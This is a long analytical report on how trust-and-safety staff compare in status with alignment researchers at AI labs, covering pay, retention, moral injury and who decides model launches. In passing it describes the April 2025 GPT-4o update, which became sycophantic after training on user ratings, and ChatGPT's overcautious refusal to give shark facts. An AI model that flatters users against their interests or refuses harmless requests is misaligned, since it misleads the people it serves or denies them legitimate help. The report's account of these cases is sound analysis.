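Whether harm prevention matters less than research on catastrophic risk depends partly on numbers that nobody has. Consider a hypothetical team of analysts that saves ten lives a year by spotting credible threats of violence, and a research team of the same size that slightly reduces the chance of a catastrophe that would kill eight billion people. Reducing that chance by one in ten billion would save 0.8 lives on average, far fewer than the analysts save, while reducing it by one in a hundred million would save 80. No experiment could distinguish between these two reductions, and counting future generations would shift the comparison much further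 toward research.

Alignment research may be more important on average, and many people who do it sincerely believe so. But trust-and-safety staff also work on some of the more important problems, and some alignment research addresses lesser ones. An analyst who catches someone trying to make a biological weapon is working to prevent a catastrophe, which is probably not true of a researcher who makes a chatbot slightly less flattering.

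There is less support for the claim that T&S work is easier. At Facebook, Willner helped build a database of known child abuse images. Twelve colleagues with a year's experience, from universities such as Stanford and Harvard, sorted the material independently and agreed only about 40 percent of the time. Willner doesn't say how many categories there were, and chance agreement would be much lower with ten than with two. Still, he would have expected the most consensus on this material, and he says agreement was lower in most other areas.

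He thinks moderators fail mainly at classification (deciding which cases a rule covers) rather than at choosing the right values. Almost everyone agreed that Facebook should allow the Pulitzer Prize-winning photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam, but thousands of reviewers had to recognize the picture to apply that exception. A longer rulebook doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can consult a hundred pages while making a thousand decisions a day.

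Software has since taken over some of this difficulty. Willner says he and a few engineers gave GPT-4 the written policy and, within a week or two, got it to match his decisions more than 90 percent of the time. Someone still has to write a policy that produces the right decisions. Willner (2026) says in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale* that interpreting policy was always harder than handling the volume. He now runs a company that sells moderation software, so he has a commercial interest, but his point fits the Facebook example. Routine review is often tedious rather than intellectually hard, while writing rules and investigating organized abuse are hard, though in a different way from inventing a method of scalable oversight.

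The most defensible claim is that the two groups work on different subjects, though it is only partly true. Yudkowsky and Aguirre claimed no more than this in their remarks to Albergotti. Willner points out that reinforcement learning depends on examples of good behavior, and that a person or a model has to sort the good from the bad. Alignment therefore involves the same classification problem as moderation. He says that ChatGPT wouldn't give users facts about sharks when it launched, because OpenAI had trained it to avoid violence and it had overgeneralized.

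Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from. An enforcement analyst works on nearly the same subject as a researcher who trains a model to refuse criminals' requests, though on a quite different one from a researcher working on debate. Working on different subjects is not itself a reason to rank one person above another.

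### Purity and dirty work

In *Status and Status Strain in the Professions* (1981), the sociologist Andrew Abbott tried to explain why professionals and the public often admire different people. He argued that professionals most respect colleagues whose work is "pure", meaning that they can apply the profession's knowledge without dealing with the complications of ordinary life. A family doctor sees a frightened patient who has several complaints at once and can't afford time off work. By the time a specialist gets involved, the doctor has turned some of this into a well-defined medical question. The public tends to admire people who confront disorder directly, so patients may greatly admire a front-line practitioner who has low status among her peers.

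A sextortion case passes through a lab in a similar way. The reviewer reads the threats, the analyst traces the blackmailer's other account, and the researcher gets the general problem of how models handle fictional excuses. Abbott's theory would predict that colleagues respect the researcher most, while outsiders may well think more of the analyst. No published survey of lab staff has tested either prediction.

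The theory fits less well in other respects. Abbott was explaining ranks within a single profession, and safety researchers and T&S staff don't share one. If purity determined status, theorists should also outrank people who run experiments on messy real systems. But Anthropic wants alignment researchers who see themselves as both scientists and engineers and will take on neglected tasks outside their job description.

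*Work and honor in the law* contrasts Abbott's idea with a rival theory that lawyers gain prestige by serving powerful clients. At a lab, this theory would also rank the analyst below the researcher, since the analyst protects a teenager who isn't a customer and the researcher improves the company's main product. A job that is messy but serves powerful people, such as tracking hackers and briefing governments about them, could help separate the theories. If colleagues admire that work, it would count against Abbott's theory. *Professional Impurities*, a critique of Abbott, argues that some kinds of impurity raise a professional's status while others threaten it. Anthropic pays its cyber analysts more than its child-safety analysts, which fits the rival theory slightly better, but pay is a poor measure of respect.

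The American sociologist Everett Hughes used "dirty work" to mean tasks that are physically disgusting, seem degrading, or conflict with people's idea of themselves as good. T&S can be all three, since child abuse images are disgusting, clearing a queue can look menial, and strangers accuse moderators of censorship. Hughes also noticed that respectable people may want dirty work done but prefer not to know much about it. Techdirt describes this attitude toward social media, where everyone complains about moderation but "no one wants to use an unmoderated platform".

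Hughes observed that occupations often rise by passing their dirty work down to someone else. This fits the labs fairly well, since their employees already leave some of the review to contractors. But he didn't think dirty work always lowers status. Doctors handle blood and diseased bodies, which is part of what makes them impressive. The effect on status depends on whether the unpleasant task belongs to a role people already respect, so a lab could raise the status of child-safety work without making it less disturbing.

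Automation might also change the ranking. Willner thinks it is morally urgent to have software review content, and compares improving moderators' working conditions to designing a better radiation suit when a robot could do the job. If software did the reviewing, the remaining T&S staff would spend more time writing rules and checking results. That work is purer by Abbott's standard, and their colleagues might respect it more.

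### Two job listings

Some evidence suggests that the divide is smaller than the argument over definitions implies. Anthropic's March 2026 advertisement for alignment researchers lists "Safeguards Research" among seven current topics, alongside scalable oversight and research on how misalignment might arise, with no indication that it is less central. Safeguards Research covers defenses against people who try to trick a model and automated systems for detecting risks before a launch, so protection against misuse can count as alignment research at Anthropic.

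However, the advertisement is for researchers, and Anthropic says the job focuses on risks from powerful future systems. The advertisement shows that the company accepts the subject, but not that it respects the people who enforce the rules.

The effective altruism movement's *Opportunities Board* provides better evidence about enforcement. It lists Anthropic's Safeguards Enforcement Analyst for violence and extremism under "AI safety & policy" and describes the job as a route to "direct high impact on an important cause". The analyst reviews dangerous content and designs the enforcement process, which is T&S work. The listing is informative because effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them worry about catastrophic risks from AI, so they might be expected to leave out ordinary T&S jobs.

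This suggests that some people concerned with catastrophic risk consider enforcement relevant, but not that they admire it as much as research. The board also recommends the job for building skills and career capital, so its editors may see it partly as a step toward something else. They list other Anthropic jobs too, including one for an economist, so the employer's name may have mattered more than the duties. Extremism is also closer to mass violence than most T&S work is, so a listing for an advertising-fraud analyst would be stronger evidence.

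### Cyberattacks as shared ground

Computer hacking is the clearest example of a subject that both groups now handle. Hackers already harm companies and their customers, so stopping them is work on present-day harm. But Vykhrest lists AI-enabled cyberattacks among the catastrophic risks, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini do the same for large-scale breaches.

An attack on a dentist's billing system, an attack on a power grid and a legitimate security test may all begin with much the same request to find a flaw in some software. This is Willner's classification problem again, and a lab can approach it in two ways. A researcher can change how the model responds to such requests. Anthropic's alignment researchers may build tools to measure how well AI-generated jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) work. An analyst can look at the account, where a long series of requests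 may show more clearly than a single one what the user is trying to do.

The cyber enforcement analyst at Anthropic needs SQL or Python to search data for threats. She reports the filter's mistakes to engineers so they can make it catch more attackers and flag fewer innocent users. She also tells policy staff when a case shows a gap in the rules. It would be odd to call only the researcher's half of this work AI safety, since a determined attacker will use any weakness that either half leaves.

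Some cases would fall mainly to one group. If a hacker bought access to a model from an illegal reseller, T&S staff would have to work out who was behind the account. If he instead ran an open model (one whose weights anyone can download) on his own computer, T&S staff at the company that made it could do very little, because there would be no account to ban. Any protection would have to come from how researchers trained the model or from the victims' own security.

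## Do these gaps make trust-and-safety staff leave?

Trust-and-safety (T&S) analysts have reasons to quit if they earn less than researchers, see few jobs above their own and hear that their work isn't real AI safety, but they might leave for other reasons, such as images that keep them awake, night shifts or a better-paid offer from another company. No AI lab appears to publish exit rates for its T&S staff. In interviews, mostly about social media and other online platforms, T&S staff give many reasons for leaving, few of which are clearly about status.

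### Which reasons could a status gap cause?

People who are laid off don't choose to leave, but status could still affect whom a company lays off. One T&S professional told Shulruff and Menking that layoffs touch every department but that T&S is "usually really gutted." At Twitter, however, higher pay and prestige didn't protect T&S engineers, who usually have more of both than reviewers. After Elon Musk bought the company, it cut its T&S staff by 30 percent worldwide and its T&S engineers by 80 percent, according to *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*, from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator.

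Distressing material is a separate reason to leave, though it affects some people more than others. One of Shulruff and Menking's interviewees wanted to move on after seeing explicit images every day, while another said that child abuse material affected her less than it affected most of her peers. Respect may help people cope. Shulruff and Menking cite a 2023 study by Ruth Spence and colleagues, which found that moderators of child abuse material valued having other people recognize that the work was important. A company that thinks little of its reviewers might also hire too few of them, so that each one sees more distressing material.

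Shift work has less to do with status, because somebody has to handle threats of violence at night, just as hospitals need doctors overnight. But status may influence who gets the night shifts and whether they can refuse them.

Of the reasons analysts might leave, pay and promotion are the most closely tied to the gaps between them and researchers. An analyst who resents earning less than a researcher may still have nowhere better to go, so her decision to leave probably depends more on what other employers would pay her. Blocked promotion gives her a stronger reason to look elsewhere, since another company may offer the senior job that hers doesn't have.

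Some reasons for leaving come from outside the company. After Musk released internal Twitter documents to journalists, T&S workers faced death threats, rape threats and doxxing that forced them to flee their homes, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. The Trump administration has also restricted skilled-worker visas for people involved in what it calls censorship. Raising T&S staff's status among their colleagues would do little to solve either problem.

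### Moral injury

Moral injury is the distress people feel when they take part in, witness or fail to prevent something that violates their moral beliefs. *Examining Moral Injury in the Trust and Safety Profession* (Skeadas, Louie and Roberts, 2026) traces the idea to research on Vietnam veterans. An early definition required a betrayal by someone with legitimate authority in a high-stakes situation. Later research on veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan focused more on what the person had done or failed to prevent.

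In T&S work, this distress may often come from seeing a harm that the company could reduce but has chosen not to. Suppose an analyst reports that blackmailers are using film scripts to get around a filter, and the product team postpones the fix for three months. She keeps reading messages to new victims, knowing how the company could have protected some of them. The status gap contributed to her distress if the product team would have acted on the same warning from a researcher; otherwise, the company's priorities were to blame.

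Some T&S staff describe this kind of powerlessness. Staff told the 5Rights Foundation, a children's rights group, that executives overrode their safety advice, according to *New 5Rights report exposes how tech companies silence Trust & Safety teams*. *Trust and safety workers on why they're not speaking out* reports that readers who wrote to the technology newsletter Platformer said they lacked the leverage to change their companies' positions. Neither source compares T&S staff with researchers, who may get overruled too.

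Knowing a company's plans may ease the distress. In *Through to Thriving* (Navaroli, 2025), Jerrel Peterson, Spotify's director of content policy, recalls people asking how he slept at night. He could sleep because he had seen the company's plans and knew that help was coming for certain problems. A director is more likely than a queue reviewer to see those plans, so higher status could protect people from distress.

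But praise and promotion don't necessarily help. Skeadas and colleagues think moral injury often arises when people get praised or promoted for work that conflicts with their conscience. An analyst could win an award for running an efficient queue while believing the company should have fixed the product instead.

Skeadas and colleagues call moral injury a recurring condition on trust-and-safety teams, but they don't estimate how many people have it or how many leave because of it. They say at least half of combat veterans show signs of it, but that figure can't be applied to office workers. They call for more research.

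### What T&S staff tell interviewers

*The End of Trust and Safety?* (Moran et al., 2025) gives the most direct account of how layoffs changed the field. It draws on interviews with 20 trust-and-safety professionals, including people from gaming companies, marketplaces and AI platforms, about their work in light of the 2022–23 layoffs. Interviewees described companies cutting jobs, reorganizing teams and narrowing what those teams could do. Career paths and the departments where people had expected to build careers both became less stable.

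In Shulruff and Menking's summary of the study, job insecurity combined with extreme content, professional pressure and public misunderstanding to harm people's well-being. Written policies didn't always fit real cases, and staff felt responsible for outcomes that depended partly on other teams. Jackson quotes one participant who suspected that companies were testing "how little moderation they can do" around elections.

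This is good evidence that job insecurity worries T&S staff, and it is somewhat more relevant to AI labs than a study of social media alone would be. It doesn't show that they leave because researchers outrank them. Moran and colleagues interviewed only T&S professionals, with no comparison group of researchers, and 20 interviews can't establish how often people quit.

In Shulruff and Menking's larger study, the most common reason for staying among the 47 interviewees was a desire to protect people. Many also mentioned difficult problems and good colleagues. Fewer brought up pay or recognition, and those who did disagreed about whether these mattered. One woman said every job she had held since her first T&S role felt a little boring by comparison. Interviewees also complained that colleagues saw them as a cost center or as people who block new products. It seems that T&S staff can dislike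 their low status and stay anyway.

However, 45 of the 47 still worked in technology and in T&S or a related job. People who had left for teaching or nursing would be much harder to find at T&S events or through T&S contacts, and they may have cared more about pay and respect.

At TrustCon in July 2025, trust-and-safety workers described colleagues leaving, or doing only the minimum, as companies weakened their safety policies. Others were taking medical leave for burnout, often before resigning, according to Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025). Exit rates don't count people who stay but do only the minimum, though a company loses much of their work too.

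### Why surveys don't settle it

The Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA) excluded people who had lost their jobs or were unemployed from its 2024 pay survey, so the results can't show who left or why. Its second survey, the *Global Compensation Survey for T&S Professionals*, was open to anyone who had worked in the field within the past 12 months. TSPA hopes to share the findings with its members in early to mid-2027.

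TSPA's *2026 Global Compensation Survey for T&S Professionals* (2026) covers satisfaction and contract status as well as pay, according to its introduction, so it could show whether people on lower salaries are less satisfied. But TSPA promises not to publish anything that identifies an employer, so readers won't be able to compare Anthropic with Meta. Someone who left the field two years ago isn't eligible, and the sample will include safety researchers only if they also do T&S work.

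Cybersecurity staff also fight attackers and prevent losses that nobody sees, so surveys of them offer a rough baseline for T&S staff. Only 34 percent of more than 500 security workers planned to stay in their current roles, according to Security Today's *Security Professionals Eye the Exit as Retention Rates Plummet* (2026). *Cyber Exodus* (2026) cites another survey, in which 48 percent felt exhausted from keeping up with new threats and technologies, and 47 percent felt overwhelmed by their workload. If TSPA found that half of T&S staff were thinking of leaving, they would look no more restless than security workers, and many people who think about leaving never do.

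Quit rates among contracted reviewers would provide little evidence about whether a well-paid Anthropic analyst quits because researchers get more respect. Contracted reviewers often face quotas, low pay and constant exposure to disturbing material, which could lead them to quit for other reasons. Skeadas and colleagues describe lawsuits by Kenyan moderators who reported post-traumatic stress disorder, depression and anxiety after labeling graphic content for Meta and OpenAI through the contractor Sama.

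### What the labs' retention figures measure

The best-known retention figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks employment data. It found that 80 percent of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years after they joined. The figures were 78 percent for Google DeepMind, 67 percent for OpenAI and 64 percent for Meta, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*.

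These figures are company-wide, so they can hide large differences between occupations. If a lab hired 1,000 people, 100 of them for T&S, and 800 remained after two years, it would report 80 percent retention whether 50 or 95 of the T&S staff had stayed. In the first case, the retention rate would be 50 percent for T&S staff and 83 percent for everyone else. In the second, the rates would be 95 and 78 percent.

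Anthropic first released Claude to the public in March 2023, so given their hiring dates, few of the people in SignalFire's Anthropic sample can have been enforcement analysts. A retention rate also doesn't separate resignations from dismissals.

More recent data from the research firm Zeki cover researchers and engineers but leave out most T&S analysts, because Zeki excluded managers and non-technical staff. The firm tracked 20,900 people at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired 22 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in 2025, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures fell from about 12 in mid-2023 to roughly 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

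Even for researchers, hires per departure is a poor measure of retention. A lab with 1,000 researchers that loses 100 and hires 200 has a ratio of 2. If it hires 1,000 instead, the ratio rises to 10, although a tenth of its researchers left in both cases. Anthropic's ratio is high partly because it has been growing fast.

### Dave Willner's departure from OpenAI

Dave Willner became OpenAI's head of trust and safety in February 2022 and announced in July 2023 that he was stepping down. He is the most prominent trust-and-safety leader to have left an AI lab, so his departure might seem like clear evidence that low status makes these staff leave.

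Willner's stated reasons for stepping down as OpenAI's head of trust and safety don't support a link to these gaps. In a LinkedIn post quoted in TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Head of Trust and Safety Steps Down for Advisory Role*, he wrote that OpenAI was "going through a high-intensity phase" and that his children were too, so he had to put one of them first. He planned to spend the summer teaching the children to swim and ride bikes, and he also wanted to help smaller companies and people early in their careers. Neowin noted that he reported no problems with the job itself. He agreed to advise OpenAI until the end of the year, which suggests a fairly friendly parting.

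OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took over the team temporarily. OpenAI told The Verge, in a statement that Techyes reproduces, that it was looking for "a technically-skilled lead" to design and build systems for safe use. This is weak evidence that OpenAI valued engineering over the policy expertise on which Willner had built his career, because the statement describes the person OpenAI wanted next, and a company with a rapidly growing product had practical reasons to want more automation.

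A farewell post is also unlikely to contain complaints, since people rarely criticize an employer they still advise. Willner's job may have been so demanding because OpenAI gave the team too few people, which could in turn have reflected the team's low status, but no public evidence shows that this happened. Evidence for a status explanation would be, for example, that Willner had asked for more staff or authority and OpenAI had refused while granting similar requests from research teams.

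He also already held the top trust-and-safety job at OpenAI, so his departure can't show how blocked promotion affects an analyst several levels down. And he didn't leave the field. The Berkman Klein Center at Harvard lists him as a co-founder of Zentropi, which makes a model for classifying content.

### Prestigious researchers leave too

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike resigned from the company in May 2024. They had led its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems far more capable than people. Leike complained that safety had increasingly "taken a backseat" at OpenAI. Fortune (2024) reported that by August at least eight more people who had worked on the safety of future AI had left, including the co-founder John Schulman.

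Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026 without giving a specific reason. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes his letter, where he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions." Others left OpenAI that year, including David Robinson of its safety team. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported his resignation in October.

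These people had prestigious jobs in a highly paid occupation, so neither prestige nor pay is enough to keep someone. Leike's complaint sounds like the moral injury that trust-and-safety staff describe. Outside experts may admire a researcher's papers while her own company ignores her advice, and a researcher who joined to prevent a catastrophe may care more about having her advice followed.

Recognition probably affects retention. DeepMind's hiring figures worsened around the time it began to restrict publication, with a tougher review process and a six-month embargo on some papers. Zeki's researchers think the restrictions may have weakened the lab's appeal to people who care most about research. But current and former staff also told Nolan about better-paid offers from rivals, low morale and frustration with Google's position in the AI race, so it is unclear how much the publication rules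 contributed. If researchers leave partly because publishing has become harder, analysts, who usually can't publish their casework at all, may also care about recognition more than they say.

News coverage makes it hard to compare how often safety researchers and trust-and-safety staff leave. A famous scientist's resignation letter gets international attention, while an analyst on a child-safety queue may leave without anyone outside her team noticing. Researchers also have more employers competing to hire them and can often afford to resign on principle. Researchers could therefore leave more often than analysts, even if low status made the analysts much less happy.

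### Who is hiring the people who leave?

Some T&S staff who leave social media companies may be moving to AI labs. Willner worked at Facebook and Airbnb before OpenAI, according to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Dave Willner*, and Anthropic's head of threat intelligence came from Coinbase. Pay is a strong attraction. Going by advertised salaries, an analyst who left Google for Anthropic could roughly double her base pay.

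Google would record such a move as a departure and Anthropic would record it as a hire, but she would still be working in the field. The pay gap with researchers might not affect her decision, because she would be comparing one T&S job with another. Layoffs at social media companies could produce the same movement without anyone choosing to leave. There is no published count of people who have moved this way, so the only evidence is a few well-known careers.

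Good pay could also keep an unhappy analyst at a lab. If returning to a social media company would halve her salary, she might tolerate a lot of disrespect, particularly if she would also lose equity by leaving early. A low exit rate at Anthropic or OpenAI would therefore be weak evidence that its T&S staff feel respected.

### How a lab could find out

A lab could start with its own personnel records. For each employee, it would need the job, level, total pay including equity, time in the role, night shifts and hours spent with harmful material. It would count resignations, layoffs and transfers to other teams separately. It could then compare analysts and researchers at the same level, with similar pay and exposure.

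A simple comparison of exit rates could be badly misleading. In the invented example below, daily exposure to harmful material doubles the chance that someone leaves, and occupation makes no difference.

| | Daily exposure | Little exposure | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts who leave | 16 of 80 (20%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |
| Researchers who leave | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 90 (10%) | 11 of 100 (11%) |

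Within each level of exposure, the two groups leave at the same rate, even though the last column seems to show that something about being an analyst drives people out.

Holding pay constant is harder, because Anthropic's advertised salary ranges for analysts and alignment researchers don't overlap. Its Safeguards engineers are a better comparison, because their advertised pay is close to the alignment researchers'. If those engineers resigned more often than the researchers despite similar pay and exposure, the lower standing of T&S would be a plausible reason. The result wouldn't necessarily apply to analysts, who have fewer outside offers.

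Small groups would also make resignation rates hard to compare. Suppose 15 of 100 analysts and 10 of 100 researchers resign in one year. A difference at least that large would appear in about one year out of three even if both groups had the same underlying chance of leaving. A lab would need roughly 700 people in each group to reliably detect a true difference between 15 and 10 percent. Most labs would have to combine several years of records or pool their records with those of other labs.

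Adjusting for pay and exposure to disturbing work can also hide part of the harm that low status does, if a lab pays analysts less and gives them more of that work because it doesn't respect them. The lab should report exit rates both with and without the adjustments. The unadjusted gap would include these indirect effects along with unrelated ones, while the adjusted gap would come closer to the direct effect of disrespect.

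Exit interviews could help explain the numbers, but someone outside the company should probably conduct them. *Cyber Exodus* cites a survey in which 60 percent of cybersecurity workers said they were unlikely to tell management about stress or burnout. An analyst who needs a reference has little reason to be more candid on her last day, but she might give a fuller answer six months later.

A trial would give the clearest answer. A lab could randomly choose half its trust-and-safety teams and give their analysts a formal role in launch reviews for a year, without changing their pay, cases or shifts. If fewer of them resigned than in the other teams, greater influence would be the likely cause. The lab could also ask both groups whether colleagues took their advice seriously, to check that the new role had raised the analysts' standing.

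## Who is heard before a launch?

A formal role in launch reviews can mean being informed, being consulted or having a decision right. Suppose a lab is about to let its chatbot edit photographs, and an analyst expects blackmailers to use it to make fake nude pictures of teenagers. If the product manager only sends her the launch date, he has informed her. If he asks for her opinion but can launch anyway, he has consulted her. She has a decision right only if the launch needs her approval or she can delay it herself.

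People can influence a launch without a decision right, and those who have one can still come under pressure. A chief executive may cancel a feature because a trusted colleague dislikes it, or may pressure an analyst whose signature the rules require. But a decision right is most useful to someone whose colleagues don't respect her, because they still need her approval. An adviser depends more on her standing, so a status gap probably does the most damage where trust-and-safety (T&S) staff can only advise.

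### Which risks trigger a formal review?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the company's rules for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. It tracks whether a model can help make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or speed up AI research itself. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

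Each capability has two thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold for biology if it meaningfully helps someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. OpenAI then has to put adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it opens a new route to severe harm, such as designing a dangerous new pathogen. OpenAI then needs safeguards during development too, and has to halt development until it has worked out what they should be.

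The cyber threshold slowed OpenAI's model development in 2026. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed that an upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused work on Astra, stopped about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold. OpenAI also required a new kind of monitoring, which uses roughly 20 percent extra computing, for its most capable training runs. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first.

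A formal category can slow a lab down even when the delay is expensive. The cyber category covers human hackers as well as models that act on their own, so either misuse or misalignment can trigger the review if the harm is large enough.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also covers only catastrophic risks, which Anthropic describes as threats to human existence or the stability of global systems. Its thresholds include AI that helps people with basic technical training make biological weapons, AI that could secretly sabotage institutions that rely on it, and AI that could replace leading research teams.

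It is less clear what Anthropic has to do when a model crosses a threshold. Since February 2026, the company has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and it says it can't commit to following those recommendations on its own. It publishes Risk Reports that explain whether it thinks a model's benefits justify the risks. GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, calls these reports valuable but notes that they still rely largely on Anthropic's account of itself. GovAI also thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow.

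### Who makes the decision?

At OpenAI, staff test a new model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders, reviews the report and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, the group also reviews a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm and the evidence that OpenAI's protections would work. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests or recommend stronger protections.

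The group does not make the final decision, however. The table shows who can do what under OpenAI's rules.

| Who | Part in the decision |
|---|---|
| Staff who test the model and its safeguards | Supply the evidence |
| Safety Advisory Group | Judges the evidence and makes a recommendation |
| Chief executive, or someone he designates | Decides, and may accept the remaining risk |
| Safety committee of the board | Can review the decision and demand information |
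| Board of directors | Can reverse the decision or order a different course |
| Other employees | Can request a summary of the results and report suspected violations |

OpenAI says that its leaders can decide without the advisory group, so the group can't block a launch by refusing to finish its review. The leaders also appoint the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The group can make some smaller decisions, such as whether a borderline model falls under the framework.

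Anthropic says its current governance commitments are similar to those in its previous policy. That policy gave the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy.

Under these rules, an ordinary safety researcher has no more power to stop a launch than an ordinary analyst. But she has an advantage in a formal review, because it starts with tests of what the model can do, which researchers usually design. If she finds that a model can plan a cyberattack, the advisory group has to consider her result, but an analyst who notices a new kind of romance scam has to find someone willing to listen.

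Trust-and-safety work also enters the review. OpenAI can argue that a dangerous model is safe to release by showing that its monitoring would catch malicious users before they did too much harm. The suggested evidence includes how quickly human review teams have detected and acted on past abuse. A report from the head of enforcement that her team needs three days to investigate a suspected bomb-maker would weaken the case for launching. Anthropic's safeguards against weapons-making likewise include threat intelligence, and the company recommends that developers be able to detect and act on rule violations quickly. Enforcement staff could therefore have considerable influence over a launch, but only when the risk is catastrophic.

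These rules may change. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but in August it announced that it was rewriting the framework because its systems had outgrown it. Whether the team behind the framework still exists is also disputed. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, and that OpenAI replied that it still exists.

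### Is there a similar review for fraud and harassment?

If criminals used a chatbot to steal $2,000 from each of a million people, the total damage would be $2 billion, a hundredth of even $200 billion. A single case of harassment that ends in a suicide is far below the threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

Ordinary fraud probably wouldn't count as new either. Under the framework, a harm isn't new if someone could have caused it at the same scale and cost with the tools available in 2021. AI might make fraud cheap enough to count as new, but it would still have to be severe.

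OpenAI set a high threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and it says its other safety work deals with smaller harms. This is a sensible reason not to send every possible scam to the chief executive. A company that updates its models every few weeks couldn't check each update for every kind of abuse as carefully as it checks for biological weapons risks.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion, which includes using AI for political manipulation, from the framework because it didn't meet the new definition of severe harm. The company now handles it through its rules for model behavior, its bans on political campaigning and its investigations of influence operations. Much of this is trust-and-safety work. An analyst who investigates influence operations can still warn that a new model is unusually persuasive, but the warning no longer triggers a review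 by the advisory group.

Anthropic similarly leaves concerns other than catastrophe to its Usage Policy and its research on AI's effects on society, though it tests models for everyday abuse before launch. Neither lab appears to have published what test result on fraud or harassment would automatically delay a release. They may have internal limits, and child sexual abuse material is subject to law as well as policy, so the lack of a published limit doesn't prove that they would release a model regardless of its results.

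### What the job descriptions offer

Anthropic's enforcement analyst for safety evaluations runs some of those tests. Anthropic gives her a "central role" in making sure models meet its standards before and after launch. She also tells the relevant people when a new model behaves worse than the old one and pushes for fixes.

Suppose she finds that a new model helps with 8 percent of test requests for sextortion messages, up from 2 percent. The launch is on Thursday, and a fix would take two weeks. Her duties clearly include reporting the problem and arguing for the fix. The advertisement does not give her the right to delay the launch or identify who would decide. Because she produced the evidence, she is in a stronger position than someone the company only consults, but she still needs a more powerful colleague to act on it.

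OpenAI's senior operations analyst gets involved later, and may prepare the human review, escalation routes and monitoring that a new product needs. OpenAI wants someone who can "drive decisions across teams without formal authority," so the analyst will have to get her way by persuading people. The phrase is only weak evidence that OpenAI looks down on the job, because technology companies often use similar ones in advertisements for product and project managers, some of whom are very influential.

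The work of trust-and-safety staff could delay a launch in practice. A product manager may not want to release a feature if nobody is ready to handle the complaints, particularly after a recent scandal. But the manager could also launch on time and ask the staff to do their best with a smaller review team.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025 is the best-documented case of a lab launching a model despite doubts from its own testers. The update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, much more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to please users at the expense of truth or the users' own interests. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and published a long account of its mistakes in early May.

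By that account, OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like agreement, so rewarding a model for high ratings can teach it to agree too much. OpenAI thought this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

Before launch, the update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some of the company's experts who talked to the model thought its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't specifically identify sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation for sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

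OpenAI had to choose between the numbers and the experts' impressions. It went with the numbers and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this problem. If a sycophantic model pleases 99 users and encourages one to stop taking his medication, it gets 99 good ratings, or 100 if he is pleased too. The harm would show up weeks later, if at all, and not in the ratings. A person reading the conversations is much more likely to notice that something is wrong.

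OpenAI said that its hands-on testers included experienced model designers, who are likely to have high status at a lab. It didn't describe this as a case of researchers overruling trust-and-safety staff. OpenAI apparently set the doubts aside because the testers couldn't quantify them. Trust-and-safety staff may face this problem more often, since much of their evidence consists of individual cases. But an analyst with a good sycophancy test might have won the argument, and a researcher with only a hunch could have had the same trouble as the testers.

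OpenAI promised afterward to treat behavior problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, based on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to explicitly approve each model's behavior. This was an important change because harms far below the Preparedness Framework's threshold could now block a launch. But it didn't give the testers a veto, so they would still have to persuade whoever gave the approval.

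### The dispute over "adult mode"

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for adults who had verified their age. Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president whose product policy team wrote the rules for using OpenAI's products, opposed the plan. She had told colleagues that it could harm users, the Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026. She also doubted that OpenAI could keep the material away from teenagers, or that its defenses against child-exploitation content were good enough.

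OpenAI had fired her in January. According to the Journal, the company's stated reason was sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false." OpenAI said she had made valuable contributions and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised at work.

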